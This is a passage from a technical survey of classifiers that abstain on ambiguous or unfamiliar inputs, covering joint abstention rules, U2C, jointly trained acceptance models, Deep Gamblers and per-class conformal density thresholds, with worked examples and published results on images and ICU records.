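Otherwise the builder can let the classifier abstain for either reason and attach the reason to the output. If U*(x) < 1 − δ, the classifier would have abstained even if unknown inputs were impossible, and the reason is "ambiguous". If not, the possibility of an unknown input caused the abstention, and the reason is "unfamiliar". The plain gate avoids the problem, which is a good argument for it when users will see only the set.

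### Published rules for unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a classifier that returns one class or rejects. They charge ε₁ for rejecting a known input, ε₂ for predicting on an unknown one and ε₃ for correctly rejecting an unknown one. The best classifier accepts an input when

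r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) × π/(1 − π) × q(x)/p(x) < ε₁

Here r(x) is the expected loss of the best class on a known input. Setting r(x) = 1 − U*(x), ε₁ = δ and ε₂ − ε₃ = 1 gives the joint rule above. The theorem is about single classes, but the argument also covers sets because the formula depends only on the loss of the best available answer. Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019), in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*, reach the same condition for sets by training with a penalty on how much of the input space the model accepts.

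The costs can be hard to state, so Franc and colleagues also consider a user who instead wants to accept at least a given share of known inputs and at most a given share of unknown ones, while making as few errors as possible on the accepted known inputs. A third version limits the share of accepted inputs that are unknown. In all three versions, the best score is r(x) + μ q(x)/p(x) for some weight μ, and the classifier accepts inputs that score below a threshold.

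An example with three overlapping normal classes shows the effect of the weight. The classifier must accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones. With the density ratio alone, the classifier is wrong on 15.7% of the known inputs it accepts. A fixed weight of 0.2 lowers this to 14.3%, and the best weight lowers it to 13.3%. With r(x) alone, the classifier can't satisfy both limits.

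On real images the gain is much smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, Franc and colleagues had each method accept 80% of the known images and compared the error rates on those. The error was 0.676% with the highest class probability alone, 0.665% with the nearest-neighbour distance alone and 0.652% with the two combined. The difference between the last two is about one image in 8,000. The comparison also favours the combination, because examples of the unknown inputs are used to help choose its weight and each single score is a special case of it. They write that combining scores does better on every measure, but with handwritten digits as known inputs and pictures of clothing as unknown ones, a single score called ReAct ranked known above unknown in 98.5% of pairs, compared with 97.6% for the better of the two combinations.

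Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule of the same form from a different problem. They fix the share of inputs that the classifier may reject, then minimise a weighted sum of two errors: misclassifying accepted known inputs and accepting unknown ones. The solution is Chow's rule if the second error has zero weight, and a threshold on q(x)/p(x) if the first does. This threshold is a density gate when q is flat.

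Narasimhan and colleagues also show that a threshold on the class probabilities can fail badly when there is a new class. If the new class has a probability of 0.8 at some input, A has 0.15 and B has 0.05, a classifier trained only on A and B divides by their combined probability of 0.2 and gives A a probability of 0.75. The more probable the new class is, the more this division inflates the other probabilities. They prove that the best way to detect a new class is to abstain when the highest class probability is too high relative to its value with the new class included, whereas Chow's rule abstains when the highest class probability is too low.

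In practice, the rule adds any score for ambiguity to any score for unfamiliarity, and the resulting loss is provably small if both scores are close to the quantities they estimate. The main competing method is SIRC, by Xia and Bouganis, which multiplies transformed scores instead. The comparison uses the area under a curve of joint error against the share of inputs rejected, where lower is better. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and the size of the network's features as the unfamiliarity score, adding beat multiplying on all five unknown sets. On house numbers, for instance, the area was 0.223 for adding and 0.295 for multiplying.

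On ImageNet the same score gave the opposite result. Adding did worse than SIRC on all eight unknown sets, and worse than the highest class probability alone. With a different score, the residual, adding was best on five of the eight sets and worst or nearly worst on the others. In theory, adding is right when the second score estimates the density ratio well. The size of a feature vector doesn't estimate any density, so a formula that is optimal for the true ratio can easily give it too much weight. A gate may work better when only a rough score is available.

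*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) applies Chow's principle to recognition problems where new classes can occur. It assigns separate risks to accepting and rejecting because a mistake means something different in each case.

### The case against a separate gate

In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) argue against using a separate gate, an approach they call "reject or classify", for three reasons. The gate doesn't use the class probabilities, so it may reject inputs that are easy to classify or accept unknown inputs that checking those probabilities would have caught. It also treats each decision as certain, even when the score is right at the threshold. Finally, the builder cannot correct a density score that rises too slowly or too quickly.

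An alternative, U2C, treats "none of the known classes" as an extra class with its own logit. To fit this logit without any unknown inputs, the builder sets aside some known inputs and relabels the 5% with the highest unfamiliarity scores as members of the extra class. The builder then fits a small nonlinear function to these labels, which turns the unfamiliarity score into the extra class's logit. The softmax runs over all the logits together, so the extra class shares probability with the known ones.

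For example, suppose class A has a logit of 2.2 and class B has a logit of 0. Without the extra class, their probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. If the input looks familiar and the extra logit is 0, the probabilities of A, B and neither are 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. If the extra logit is 3, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.03 and 0.67, and the classifier abstains.

U2C abstains when the extra class is the most probable one. In the joint rule, this corresponds to single-class predictions with δ = 1, where abstaining on a known input has zero utility. A builder could also use the extended probabilities with other values of δ and with sets, taking the probability of the extra class as ρ(x). But this probability comes from relabelled known inputs, so it measures how much an input resembles the least typical 5% of the known data, which may be quite different from the chance that the input is unknown.

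Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz show that U2C makes fewer errors than the gate on unknown inputs exactly when U2C alone rejects more of those inputs than the gate alone does. U2C alone rejects inputs that are somewhat unfamiliar and whose class is unclear, while the gate alone rejects inputs that are very unfamiliar but get a confident prediction.

The second group is the dangerous one because it includes remote inputs such as x = 20, where the extra logit would have to match log odds of 90. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz recognise the problem and suggest choosing an unfamiliarity score that grows faster than the logits. The joint rule avoids this weakness if the density estimate is good, because it rejects every input whose density is below λ(x)/δ.

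They tested both methods on ImageNet with four unfamiliarity scores. The table shows the results for two of them. For known images, an error is a wrong class or a rejection, and for unknown images it is an acceptance. Each cell gives the gate's error in per cent, followed by the change from using U2C in points:

| Test images | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Known, ordinary | 27.4 (−0.3) | 34.1 (−0.5) |
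| Known, corrupted | 72.7 (+1.0) | 77.1 (+0.2) |
| Known, artistic renderings | 81.4 (+0.7) | 87.4 (0.0) |
| Unknown, NINCO | 73.3 (−5.1) | 30.8 (−0.4) |
| Unknown, SSB-hard | 87.1 (−2.0) | 47.2 (0.0) |
| Unknown, iNaturalist | 58.5 (−7.4) | 16.5 (−2.2) |
| Unknown, textures | 10.5 (−1.2) | 28.0 (−3.1) |
| Unknown, OpenImage-O | 55.3 (−5.9) | 21.5 (−1.9) |

Across all four scores and five unknown sets, U2C lowered the error in 18 of 20 comparisons and raised it in one, by 0.3 points. It usually improved calibration too, so the stated probabilities were closer to the share of correct answers. However, it made slightly more errors on corrupted and redrawn images of known classes, where the nearest-neighbour version also became less well calibrated.

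This is the best experimental evidence for combining the two kinds of uncertainty, but it also shows that the choice of score can matter more. On NINCO, replacing the nearest-neighbour score with the Mahalanobis score cut the gate's error by 42 points, compared with 5 points from replacing the gate. The change of score also raised the error on ordinary known images by nearly 7 points. Still, a builder with limited time should probably work on the score first.

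All three groups experimented with classifiers that return a single class. In a tie, such a classifier can only guess or abstain, so a joint rule can improve results considerably by rejecting ties. A classifier that returns sets already gets a utility of 0.65 from a two-way tie. The benefit of a joint rule over a gate is therefore likely to be smaller for sets, although these experiments can't confirm that.

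### What to do when q and π are unknown

One objection to the joint rule is that nobody knows q(x) or π. Unknown inputs are by definition missing from the builder's data, so the builder can't know in advance what a new disease, for example, will look like or how often it will occur.

This hardly matters for remote inputs but matters a lot near the edge of the data. At x = 20 the density is so small that the classifier abstains for any reasonable π and any background density that is positive there. If only 1% of inputs are unknown, λ falls to 0.00025, and the classifier returns {C} at x = 10 and even {B, C} at x = 5. If half are unknown, λ is 0.025, and only x = 0 of the six inputs gets a non-empty set. The classifier then abstains even at x = 1, where the density is highest, because the utility of returning two tied classes is too low to justify a 13% chance that the input is unknown.

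λ also depends on ε₂ − ε₃, the extra loss from answering on an unknown input. In the rule of Franc and colleagues, the share π appears only multiplied by this difference. If 1% of inputs are unknown but the extra loss is 40 times as large as in the example, λ is again about 0.01. A builder can therefore make the classifier more cautious about rare but dangerous inputs by raising the loss, without overstating how common they are.

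If q is flat, the builder needs only the number λ, and can set it from held-out known inputs so that the classifier accepts a chosen share of them. A flat q is also justified if unknown inputs are spread evenly, because among all regions that contain a given share of the known inputs, the region of highest density has the smallest volume and so accepts the fewest unknown inputs.

A density that is flat in one set of coordinates isn't flat in another, so assuming a flat density for unknown inputs is also an assumption about the features. This assumption can also be wrong. In the artificial example by Franc and colleagues, the unknown inputs cluster tightly around x = 3, where known inputs are also densest. A gate on p(x) alone would accept these unknown inputs before almost any others. Detecting them requires the ratio q(x)/p(x), which can't be calculated without some idea of where the unknown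 inputs are.

One way to avoid a flat q is to assume a relationship between the two densities. *Background Check* (Perello-Nieto, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2016) calls the distribution of the training data the foreground and considers four ways it might be related to a background distribution. This makes the assumption explicit but doesn't remove it. The version by Franc and colleagues, which limits acceptance rates, doesn't need π, but it still needs q because the builder has to estimate how many unknown inputs the classifier accepts.

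The most practical reply is to learn from the inputs that the classifier meets in use. Narasimhan and colleagues collect an unlabelled sample of these, which mixes known and unknown inputs. If m is the known share, the density of the mixture is

p_mix(x) = m p(x) + (1 − m) q(x)

They train a second model to tell labelled training inputs from inputs in the mixture, which gives an estimate of p(x)/p_mix(x). To find m, they use inputs that can't be unknown. There q(x) is 0, so p_mix(x)/p(x) equals m. If the mixture is representative of future inputs, so that m = 1 − π, the joint rule becomes

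abstain when U*(x) − (1 − δ) < p_mix(x) / (m p(x)) − 1

and neither q(x) nor π has to be specified in advance. At x = 9.9, for example, p_mix is 0.0228 and m p(x) is 0.0156. The right side is about 0.46, less than the 0.5 on the left, so the classifier returns {C} as before.

The estimate of m can be wrong because it relies on a sample of inputs that can't be unknown. Narasimhan and colleagues use a random sample of known inputs, which works if unknown inputs rarely look like known ones. If the two overlap everywhere, as in the running example, the ratio p_mix(x)/p(x) averages 1 over the known inputs, so the estimate of m is 1, as if the mixture contained no unknown inputs. Carefully chosen typical examples would be safer than random ones.

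The unknown inputs in the mixture must also resemble those the classifier will meet in use. When the unknown images in training came from the same source as those in the test, the model trained on the mixture did best on five of seven unknown sets, although only 10% of the mixture was unknown. When they came from a different source, a combination of scores that used only known images did better than that model in seven of ten comparisons. A sample from last year's patients can therefore improve the rule for unfamiliar cases that recur, but may make it worse for a disease that appears for the first time.

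## Training the abstention rule and the predictor together

The density gate and the joint rule both combine two existing models, one for class probabilities and one for density. A builder can instead train a single model with two outputs, a prediction and a decision on whether to accept the input. Training can then focus the predictor on the inputs the model will accept, and no density estimator is needed. In *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2023) designed such a model for hospitals, where it would make predictions for the easy patients and leave the others to a clinician.

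### What training minimises

Let ψ(x) be the acceptance output, which runs from 0 (abstain) to 1 (accept), and let ℓ(x, y) be the predictor's loss at x when the true class is y. With n training examples, training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ [ψ(xᵢ) ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + (1 − ψ(xᵢ)) δ] + (η/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ ∫ ψ(x) dx

The first sum counts the prediction loss where the model accepts an input and δ where it abstains. Minimizing this sum alone trains the model to abstain wherever the predictor's loss exceeds δ.

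The second sum, which Feng and colleagues added in the later version of their paper, includes the prediction loss on every example, accepted or not. Without it, a model that abstains on half the training examples learns from only the other half. It can also get stuck abstaining in a region, because the predictor never improves there once the model stops accepting examples from it.

The integral applies a penalty of λ for accepting at any point in the input space, even where there are no training examples. It is the only term that penalizes accepting inputs far from the data.

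Feng and colleagues added the terms one at a time in a small test with 100 training examples, one input feature and a numerical outcome. With the first sum alone, the model abstained far too often. With the second sum added, it accepted more inputs, but its predictions beyond the training data were wrong. It settled on a large region of consistently accurate predictions only after they added the integral. An ordinary network with an isolation forest as a separate gate was inaccurate at the edges of the data.

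### The best acceptance rule

With unlimited data, the sums become averages over the training distribution, and the whole objective is an integral over x. Let L(x) be the expected loss of the best prediction at x. Each x then contributes

p(x) [ψ(x) L(x) + (1 − ψ(x)) δ] + η p(x) L(x) + λ ψ(x)

The part that depends on ψ(x) is

ψ(x) [p(x) (L(x) − δ) + λ]

If the bracket is negative, the best choice is ψ(x) = 1, and if it is positive, the best choice is 0. Dividing by p(x) gives the rule:

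accept when L(x) < δ − λ/p(x)

This has the same form as the rule derived earlier from the chance that an input is unknown, so the model again abstains wherever the density is below λ/δ. Where data are plentiful, δ is the highest acceptable loss. The weight η no longer appears. The second sum makes no difference with unlimited data, but Feng and colleagues found that it can help a great deal when data are limited.

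The integral has to be over unweighted volume. If the penalty were an average over the training distribution, the last term would be λ p(x) ψ(x) and the rule would be L(x) < δ − λ, with the same limit on L(x) for every x. The penalty would only lower δ, and accepting inputs where the density is zero would add nothing to it.

The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible model, which neural networks can't guarantee. In simulations with 1,600 training examples, the learned boundary still roughly followed the theory. When only the uncertainty in the outcome or only the density varied, the boundary traced the contours of the one that varied. The match was looser with more features, even with 20,000 examples.

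Joint training can also teach a model to abstain where the predictor fits poorly but data are not scarce, which a density gate would not do. In another simulation, the true relationship was linear except inside a small square, where it was curved, and the predictor could only fit straight lines. The acceptance output, a flexible network, learned to abstain inside the square even though training examples were no rarer there. When the experimenters restricted the acceptance output to straight lines as well, the model accepted almost everything, including inputs in the square. They therefore recommend making the acceptance output at least as flexible as the predictor.

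### How the volume penalty is sampled

Computing the integral exactly is impractical, so each training step averages ψ over points drawn at random from a box around the data. Real examples with a loss below δ push acceptance up, while the random points push it down. Whether the model accepts an input depends on which kind is more common around it. The network therefore learns where the data are dense by comparing real inputs with random ones, without a density estimator.

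The comparison gets harder as the number of features grows. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and almost every random combination of pixel values looks like noise, so random images would mostly teach the network to reject noise. Feng and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which describes each image by its coordinates along the directions in which the training images vary most. They kept 300 components, which explain over 99% of the variation, and drew random points from the smallest box containing the training images in those coordinates. For networks that take whole images, they converted the points back into images. These images don't look like handwriting, but training on them taught the network to abstain on many unfamiliar images.

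Even this box is almost entirely empty. If the digits filled the middle half of it along each of the 300 components, they would occupy about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ of its volume, and a random point would practically never land among them. The network would learn to accept digits and reject distant points, but where it placed the boundary would depend mostly on how it interpolates between them.

Like any density, the model's density depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, replacing a blood measurement with its logarithm makes high readings relatively denser, so the model accepts them more readily. Changing the units does less harm because adjusting λ restores the same rule, but in practice it can still change which differences between inputs a network learns easily.

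### A loss for classes

The rule works with any loss, but for classification Feng and colleagues recommend the usual likelihood loss, −log P(y|x), instead of a loss on the returned set. The expected loss L(x) is then the entropy of the class probabilities, and δ is the highest acceptable entropy. The builder forms the set afterwards from the class probabilities, for example by including enough classes to reach a total probability of 90%.

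They chose this route because they knew of no suitable loss on sets of classes that targets a given coverage. A simple loss would add a penalty of 1 if the set misses the true class and a penalty of c for each class in the set. The set with the lowest expected loss then contains every class with a probability above c. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, any c between 0.1 and 0.3 gives a set with 90% coverage. If ten classes have a probability of 0.1 each, c must be below 0.1 to reach that coverage. The right c therefore depends on the class probabilities at each input, which the model hasn't learned yet. Intervals for numerical outcomes are easier, because a loss can combine the interval's width with how far outside it the outcome falls.

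This problem doesn't arise for a user who wants the most useful set rather than a given coverage. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast utility maximisation with conformal prediction, which aims at coverage and uses no loss function. The loss 1 − u(y, S) is fixed before training, so L(x) becomes 1 − U*(x) and the theorem applies. However, the choice of set changes in jumps, so it gives training no gradient. A practical version would train the class probabilities with the likelihood loss and replace entropy with 1 − U*(x) in the acceptance rule. Feng and colleagues did not test this version.

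Entropy is a workable substitute in the running example. With δ = 0.8 and λ = 0.015, and entropy measured with natural logarithms, the rule gives:

| Input x | Density p(x) | Entropy | Highest acceptable entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.151 | 0.37 | 0.70 | accept |
| 1 | 0.161 | 0.69 | 0.71 | accept |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.69 | −4.3 | abstain |
| 9.9 | 0.022 | 0.00 | 0.11 | accept |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.00 | −0.03 | abstain |
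| 20 | 7 × 10⁻³³ | 0.00 | −2 × 10³⁰ | abstain |

With many classes, entropy and utility can rank inputs differently. Suppose one input has a class with probability 0.9 and a thousand others that share the remaining 0.1 equally, while a second input is a two-way tie. Their entropies are 1.02 and 0.69, so a limit of 0.8 would reject the first and accept the second where data are plentiful. Yet under the 1.6, 0.6 utility, the first has an expected utility of 0.9 and the second 0.65. Entropy is therefore an unreliable rejection criterion for maximizing utility when there are many classes.

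### Results on digits

Feng and colleagues trained on the MNIST digits 0 to 8 and tested on four kinds of image: those same digits, the unseen digit 9, pictures of clothing, and random noise. They set δ to about 0.30, the entropy when one class has probability 0.95 and the other eight share the rest. Every method used an ensemble of five networks. The table gives the percentage of images accepted when the networks worked on the 300 components:

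| Method | Digits 0–8 | Digit 9 | Clothing | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 92.8 | 16.4 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Joint training without the volume penalty | 94.2 | 21.0 | 25.3 | 24.7 |
| Entropy threshold | 94.1 | 21.5 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Entropy threshold and isolation forest | 93.6 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 0.0 |

The volume penalty works on inputs that are plainly different from the training data. With it, the classifier accepted none of the noise and cut the clothing images it accepted by more than two thirds, while performance on the known digits fell by between one and two points. The isolation forest also rejected the noise but accepted most of the clothing images.

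The result on the digit 9 is much weaker. The entropy threshold, which uses no information about density, already rejects 78% of the nines, probably because many look like a cross between a 4 and a 7. Joint training rejects another five percentage points, but it also rejects slightly more of the known digits, and a stricter entropy threshold might have achieved some of the same gain. In networks that worked on whole images, joint training reduced the share of nines accepted from 23.0% to 14.7%, but also reduced the share of known digits accepted from 96.8% to 94.3%. Adding the isolation forest made no difference to the nines, which suggests that they do not lie in an especially sparse region. Training on random points from a mostly empty box can't help the network much with the small gaps between digits.

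In an earlier version of the paper, the methods accepted similar shares of the nines. With single networks, joint training and the entropy threshold both accepted about 90% of the known digits. Joint training accepted 16% of the clothing and 1% of the noise, while the entropy threshold accepted 38% and 62%. But joint training also accepted slightly more of the nines, 28% compared with 24%. With five networks per method, joint training was ahead on the nines by only about one point. The later version, with its extra term, improves on this, but how much joint training helps with a new class that resembles the old ones depends on the details of the set-up.

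### Results on intensive-care patients

The second test used records from MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients. Feng and colleagues trained models on patients over 50, with age removed from the features, and tested them on both age groups. The task was to predict death in hospital. The loss in the table counts δ = 0.5 for each patient on whom the model abstains:

| Method | Under 50 (unseen): accepted | Loss | Over 50: accepted | Loss |
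|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 42% | 0.478 | 81% | 0.338 |
| Joint training without the volume penalty | 55% | 0.689 | 81% | 0.338 |
| Threshold on the prediction | 66% | 0.952 | 80% | 0.333 |
| Threshold and isolation forest | 51% | 0.768 | 74% | 0.377 |

A model that abstained on every patient would have a loss of 0.5. Three of the four methods did worse than this on the younger patients, so a hospital would have been better off without their predictions. Joint training did slightly better than 0.5, but the difference is smaller than its standard error of 0.032. Its main advantage is that it avoided most of this harm while doing about as well as the threshold on the older patients.

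The results were similar for predicting how long a patient would stay. Joint training accepted 69% of the younger patients, with a loss of 0.315, while the threshold accepted 99%, with a loss of 0.367. But joint training also rejected a quarter of the older patients, while the threshold rejected almost none, and joint training had a slightly higher loss on this group, at 0.216 compared with 0.208.

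The earlier version ran the test in the other direction, training on patients up to 40 and testing on older ones. The jointly trained model and the threshold both accepted 97% of the older patients, but the joint model's loss in predicting death was 0.467, compared with 0.903 for the threshold. With so many patients accepted, the lower loss can't have come from abstaining on the unfamiliar group as a whole. The joint model's loss on the younger patients was also about half the threshold's, so its probabilities were probably better in general. Joint training helps on an unseen age group in both versions, but the model abstains much more on unfamiliar patients only in the later one.

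### Networks with an abstain output

A simpler way to learn abstention is to give the network one extra output besides the K classes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, train this output by treating classification as a bet. The network divides a stake of 1 among the classes and a reserve. If class y wins, the network gets back o times its bet b_y, plus the reserve b₀. Training maximises the average logarithm of the return, which at x is

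Σ_y P(y|x) log(o b_y + b₀)

A higher payoff o favours betting over keeping the stake in reserve. Liu and colleagues prove that o has to lie between 1 and K, because below 1 the best strategy is never to bet and above K it is always to bet the whole stake. The method works with an ordinary network, and the user can change the acceptance rate without retraining it.

The formula contains the class probabilities and the payoff but not p(x). Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, show that in general the best bet on each class is its probability divided by a constant, minus b₀/o, or zero if this is negative. With o = 1.5, if the most probable class has probability P, the best reserve is 3(1 − P), capped at 1, and the rest is bet on that class.

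*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a rule for using the output:

accept when o × (largest bet) > b₀

With o = 1.5 and the best bets, the rule in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* accepts an input exactly when P is above 0.8, which is Chow's rule with δ = 0.2. In the running example, the network accepts x = 0, where P is 0.88, and abstains at x = 1 and x = 5, where two classes tie. At x = 20 the best reserve is about 2 × 10⁻³⁹, so the network bets almost everything on C.

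Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the best reserve follows from the class probabilities without any training. They argue that training helps by improving the network's internal features. Better features might let the network react to unfamiliar inputs, and they offer a small experiment as evidence. They trained a network on two overlapping, normally distributed classes centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then tested it with a third cluster around (5, −5). The network rejected the new cluster about as readily as points on the boundary between the classes. An entropy threshold on an ordinary network rejected the cluster only after rejecting most of the other points.

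But the new cluster is centred on the extension of that boundary. The log odds of the first class against the second are 2(x₁ + x₂), which is 0 at (5, −5), so the correct class probabilities would be equal there and Chow's rule would abstain. The experiment shows that the network extended the boundary better than the ordinary network did, but it doesn't show that the network responded to the lack of data. A cluster around (5, 5) would have been a better test, because the log odds there are 20 and low density is the only reason to abstain.

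Butt and colleagues applied the method to 266,170 reports of problems with medical devices, which the network sorted into malfunction, injury, serious injury and death. Abstaining on about 10% of the reports raised accuracy on the rest from 94.7% to 97.2%, which cut the error rate by 48%. They describe this as handling epistemic uncertainty, but in their three-class illustrative example the rejected points lie along the class boundaries, where the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric. They also split the reports at random into training and test data, so they did not deliberately test the method on unfamiliar kinds of device or failure. The improvement is useful for sorting reports, but a threshold on an ordinary network's highest class probability might have produced much of it.

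The objective does not constrain the reserve far from the data, so its value there depends on how the network extrapolates. Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks also applies to the extra output. As an input is scaled up, one output almost always dominates, and chance determines whether it is a class or the reserve. The MNIST results are consistent with this. Joint training without the volume penalty also learns when to abstain, but it accepted a quarter each of the clothing and noise images, almost the same as the entropy threshold.

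Adapting the volume penalty could make the reserve depend on density. No class wins on a randomly drawn point, so the return there is b₀, and adding λ log b₀ to the objective for such points favors a larger reserve. Where real examples are rare, this term dominates and the best reserve approaches 1. This approach would still require choosing a distribution for the random points, and it would have the same difficulties with high-dimensional inputs and with new classes that resemble the known ones.

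## Setting a density threshold for each class

A density gate compares every input with the same threshold, so it can reject a whole class because the class is rare. If C made up only 1% of the training data in the running example, the density p(x) at its centre would be about 0.004, and a gate with a threshold of 0.02 would abstain on even the most typical member of C. A hospital would not want a classifier that abstains on every case of a rare disease. In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger and colleagues instead estimate a separate density p(x|y) for each class and give each class its own threshold. The classifier returns every class for which p(x|y) reaches the threshold, or ∅ if there are none.

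### Thresholds from held-out examples

The builder chooses α, the share of each class's members that the classifier may miss. Training and prediction then take a few lines:

```
train(examples, α):
    for each class y:
        split the examples of y into two parts
        estimate the density p(x|y) from the first part
        m = number of examples in the second part
        k = α(m + 1), rounded down
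        threshold[y] = k-th lowest density in the second part
                       (0 if k = 0)

classify(x):
    S = ∅
    for each class y:
        if p(x|y) ≥ threshold[y]:
            add y to S
    return S
```

Suppose a class has 99 held-out examples and α is 0.05. The threshold is then the fifth-lowest of their densities. If a new member of the class comes from the same distribution, its density is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to theirs. The classifier leaves out the class only if the new density is among the five lowest, which happens with probability 5%. The returned set therefore contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α.

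A poor density estimate makes the sets less useful but doesn't change their coverage. The threshold does have to be set on held-out examples, because a kernel estimate gives higher densities to the examples it was fitted to than to new ones. A threshold based on the fitted examples would exclude too many new members of the class.

The guarantee holds for each class separately, so coverage doesn't fall if a disease becomes more or less common. The builder can also choose a different α for each class, such as 0.01 for melanoma and 0.1 for benign moles.

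With α = 0.05, a class with fewer than 19 held-out examples gets a threshold of 0, so the classifier returns that class for every input and never returns ∅. Hechtlinger and colleagues suggest leaving very small classes out of every set instead. If the builder does this carefully, average coverage can stay at the target, but the classifier then misses every member of those classes.

The 5% is also an average over possible held-out samples, and a builder has only one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) divided about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 held-out sets of 10,000. They used each set to choose a threshold meant to reject 10% of known images, then measured how many of the remaining photographs that threshold rejected. The rates varied around 10%, following the beta distribution expected from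 theory. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is only 0.3 percentage points. But with 99 examples and α = 0.05, the same formula gives a true miss rate between about 2% and 9% in 90% of cases.

### Coverage instead of utility

In the running example, α = 0.05 means that each class accepts inputs within 1.96 of its mean. The classifier returns {A} at x = 0, because the mean of B is 2 away, which is slightly too far. It returns {A, B} at x = 1 and {C} at x = 9.9. It returns ∅ at x = 5, 10 and 20, because each is more than 1.96 from every class mean.

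A density gate with a threshold of 0.02, combined with the 1.6, 0.6 utility, gave these same answers. The two methods reject nearly the same regions, because each class makes up a third of the data and a third of its density at 1.96 from the mean is about 0.02. Where A and B overlap, class thresholds give {A, B} for every x between 0.04 and 1.96, whereas maximising expected utility gives the pair only between 0.69 and 1.31. At x = 0.1, for example, A has a probability of 0.86, but the classifier with class thresholds still includes B because the input would not be unusual for a member of B.

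The next table compares the two methods on known inputs, with ∅ counting as a set of size 0 and utility 0:

| Method | Coverage of A and B | Coverage of C | Average set size | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class thresholds, α = 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 1.27 | 0.84 |
| Gate, then highest expected utility | 88% | 95% | 1.07 | 0.87 |

The method of Mortier and colleagues maximises expected utility, so it can drop a plausible class to keep the predicted set small. Class thresholds fix the chance of leaving out the true class, whatever the size of the resulting set. A doctor who must not overlook a disease may prefer class thresholds, while one who has to choose a single treatment may prefer expected utility.

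A builder can also combine per-class thresholds with expected utility by returning ∅ if no class reaches its threshold and otherwise choosing the set with the highest expected utility. This protects rare classes from the gate's single threshold but loses the coverage guarantee. In the example, coverage of A and B would fall to 88%.

### An empty set can also mean a tie

Class thresholds are a form of conformal prediction, but most conformal classifiers apply a threshold to the class probabilities P(y|x) instead of the class densities. The guarantee works in the same way. The empty sets, however, appear in different places:

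| Input x | Class densities, α = 0.05 | Class probabilities, α = 0.05 | Class probabilities, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {A} | {A} | {A} |
| 1 | {A, B} | {A, B} | ∅ |
| 5 | ∅ | {B, C} | ∅ |
| 9.9 | {C} | {C} | {C} |
| 10 | ∅ | {C} | {C} |
| 20 | ∅ | {C} | {C} |

With α = 0.05, the threshold on the class probabilities is about 0.29. Three probabilities that sum to one can't all be below 0.29, so the classifier never returns ∅. With α = 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.72, and neither class in a two-way tie reaches it. The classifier then returns ∅ at x = 1, where data are most plentiful, and {C} at x = 20. Hechtlinger and colleagues object that such a method is most likely to return ∅ where all classes are equally probable, which is where it should return all of them. They use empty sets as a signal, though some designers of conformal methods had treated them as a defect.

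A user who gets ∅ from a conformal classifier therefore needs to know which quantity its threshold applies to. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) applies a threshold to the class probabilities of a network that classifies the spectra of short-lived astronomical events, such as supernovae. At α = 0.2, the classifier returned ∅ for 40% of the spectra from unknown classes, which the paper calls a strong sign that the event belongs to no known class. This is partly justified, because with 80% coverage no more than about 20% of known spectra can get ∅. But an unknown spectrum gets ∅ only if the network spreads its probability over several classes. At α = 0.1, the classifier returned a single class, necessarily a wrong one, for 77.5% of the unknown spectra, not far below the 89% for known spectra.

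A shared threshold on the class probabilities also misses some classes more often than others. In the running example at α = 0.05, it covers nearly all members of C but only 92.5% of the members of A and B. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) describes this as a general problem for hard and rare classes. A separate threshold for each class would fix it, but some classes have no held-out examples for setting one. The paper's method predicts the missing thresholds from the network's last layer, using the size of each class's weights, its constant term and its distance from competing classes. This helps only with classes the network has already learned.

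### Results on photographs and faces

In 2019, Hechtlinger and colleagues applied a separate density threshold to their kernel estimate for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. At 50% coverage, the sets contained 2.7 classes on average, and 25.2% of the images received an empty set. About as many received a non-empty set that did not include the true class.

These sets have low expected utility. A set that contains the true class has a utility of at most 1, so at 50% coverage their average utility was at most 0.5, compared with 0.72 for returning only the class with the highest density. The thresholds are worth using only if the benefit of returning ∅ on unknown inputs makes up for this loss.

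The evidence on that point was encouraging but limited. All 100 images of random noise got ∅, even at α = 0.01, where the thresholds are lenient. But noise was an easy test. An ordinary network gave its most probable class, "kite", an average probability of only 0.08, so a threshold on the highest class probability might have rejected the noise too. Eleven abstract paintings by Jackson Pollock were a harder test. The ordinary network gave more than 50% probability to a single class, such as "spider web" or "poncho", for seven of them, while the class thresholds gave ∅ for all eleven. But this was at α = 0.5, where a quarter of known images also got ∅. Later benchmarks with new classes that resemble the old ones are much more demanding.

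Raising α shrinks the set, but it can remove the correct class before a wrong one, as happened with one photograph of a brain coral. At α = 0.8, the classifier returned "brain coral" and "coral reef". At 0.9, it returned only "coral reef", because that class had the lower threshold, and at 0.95 it returned an empty set.

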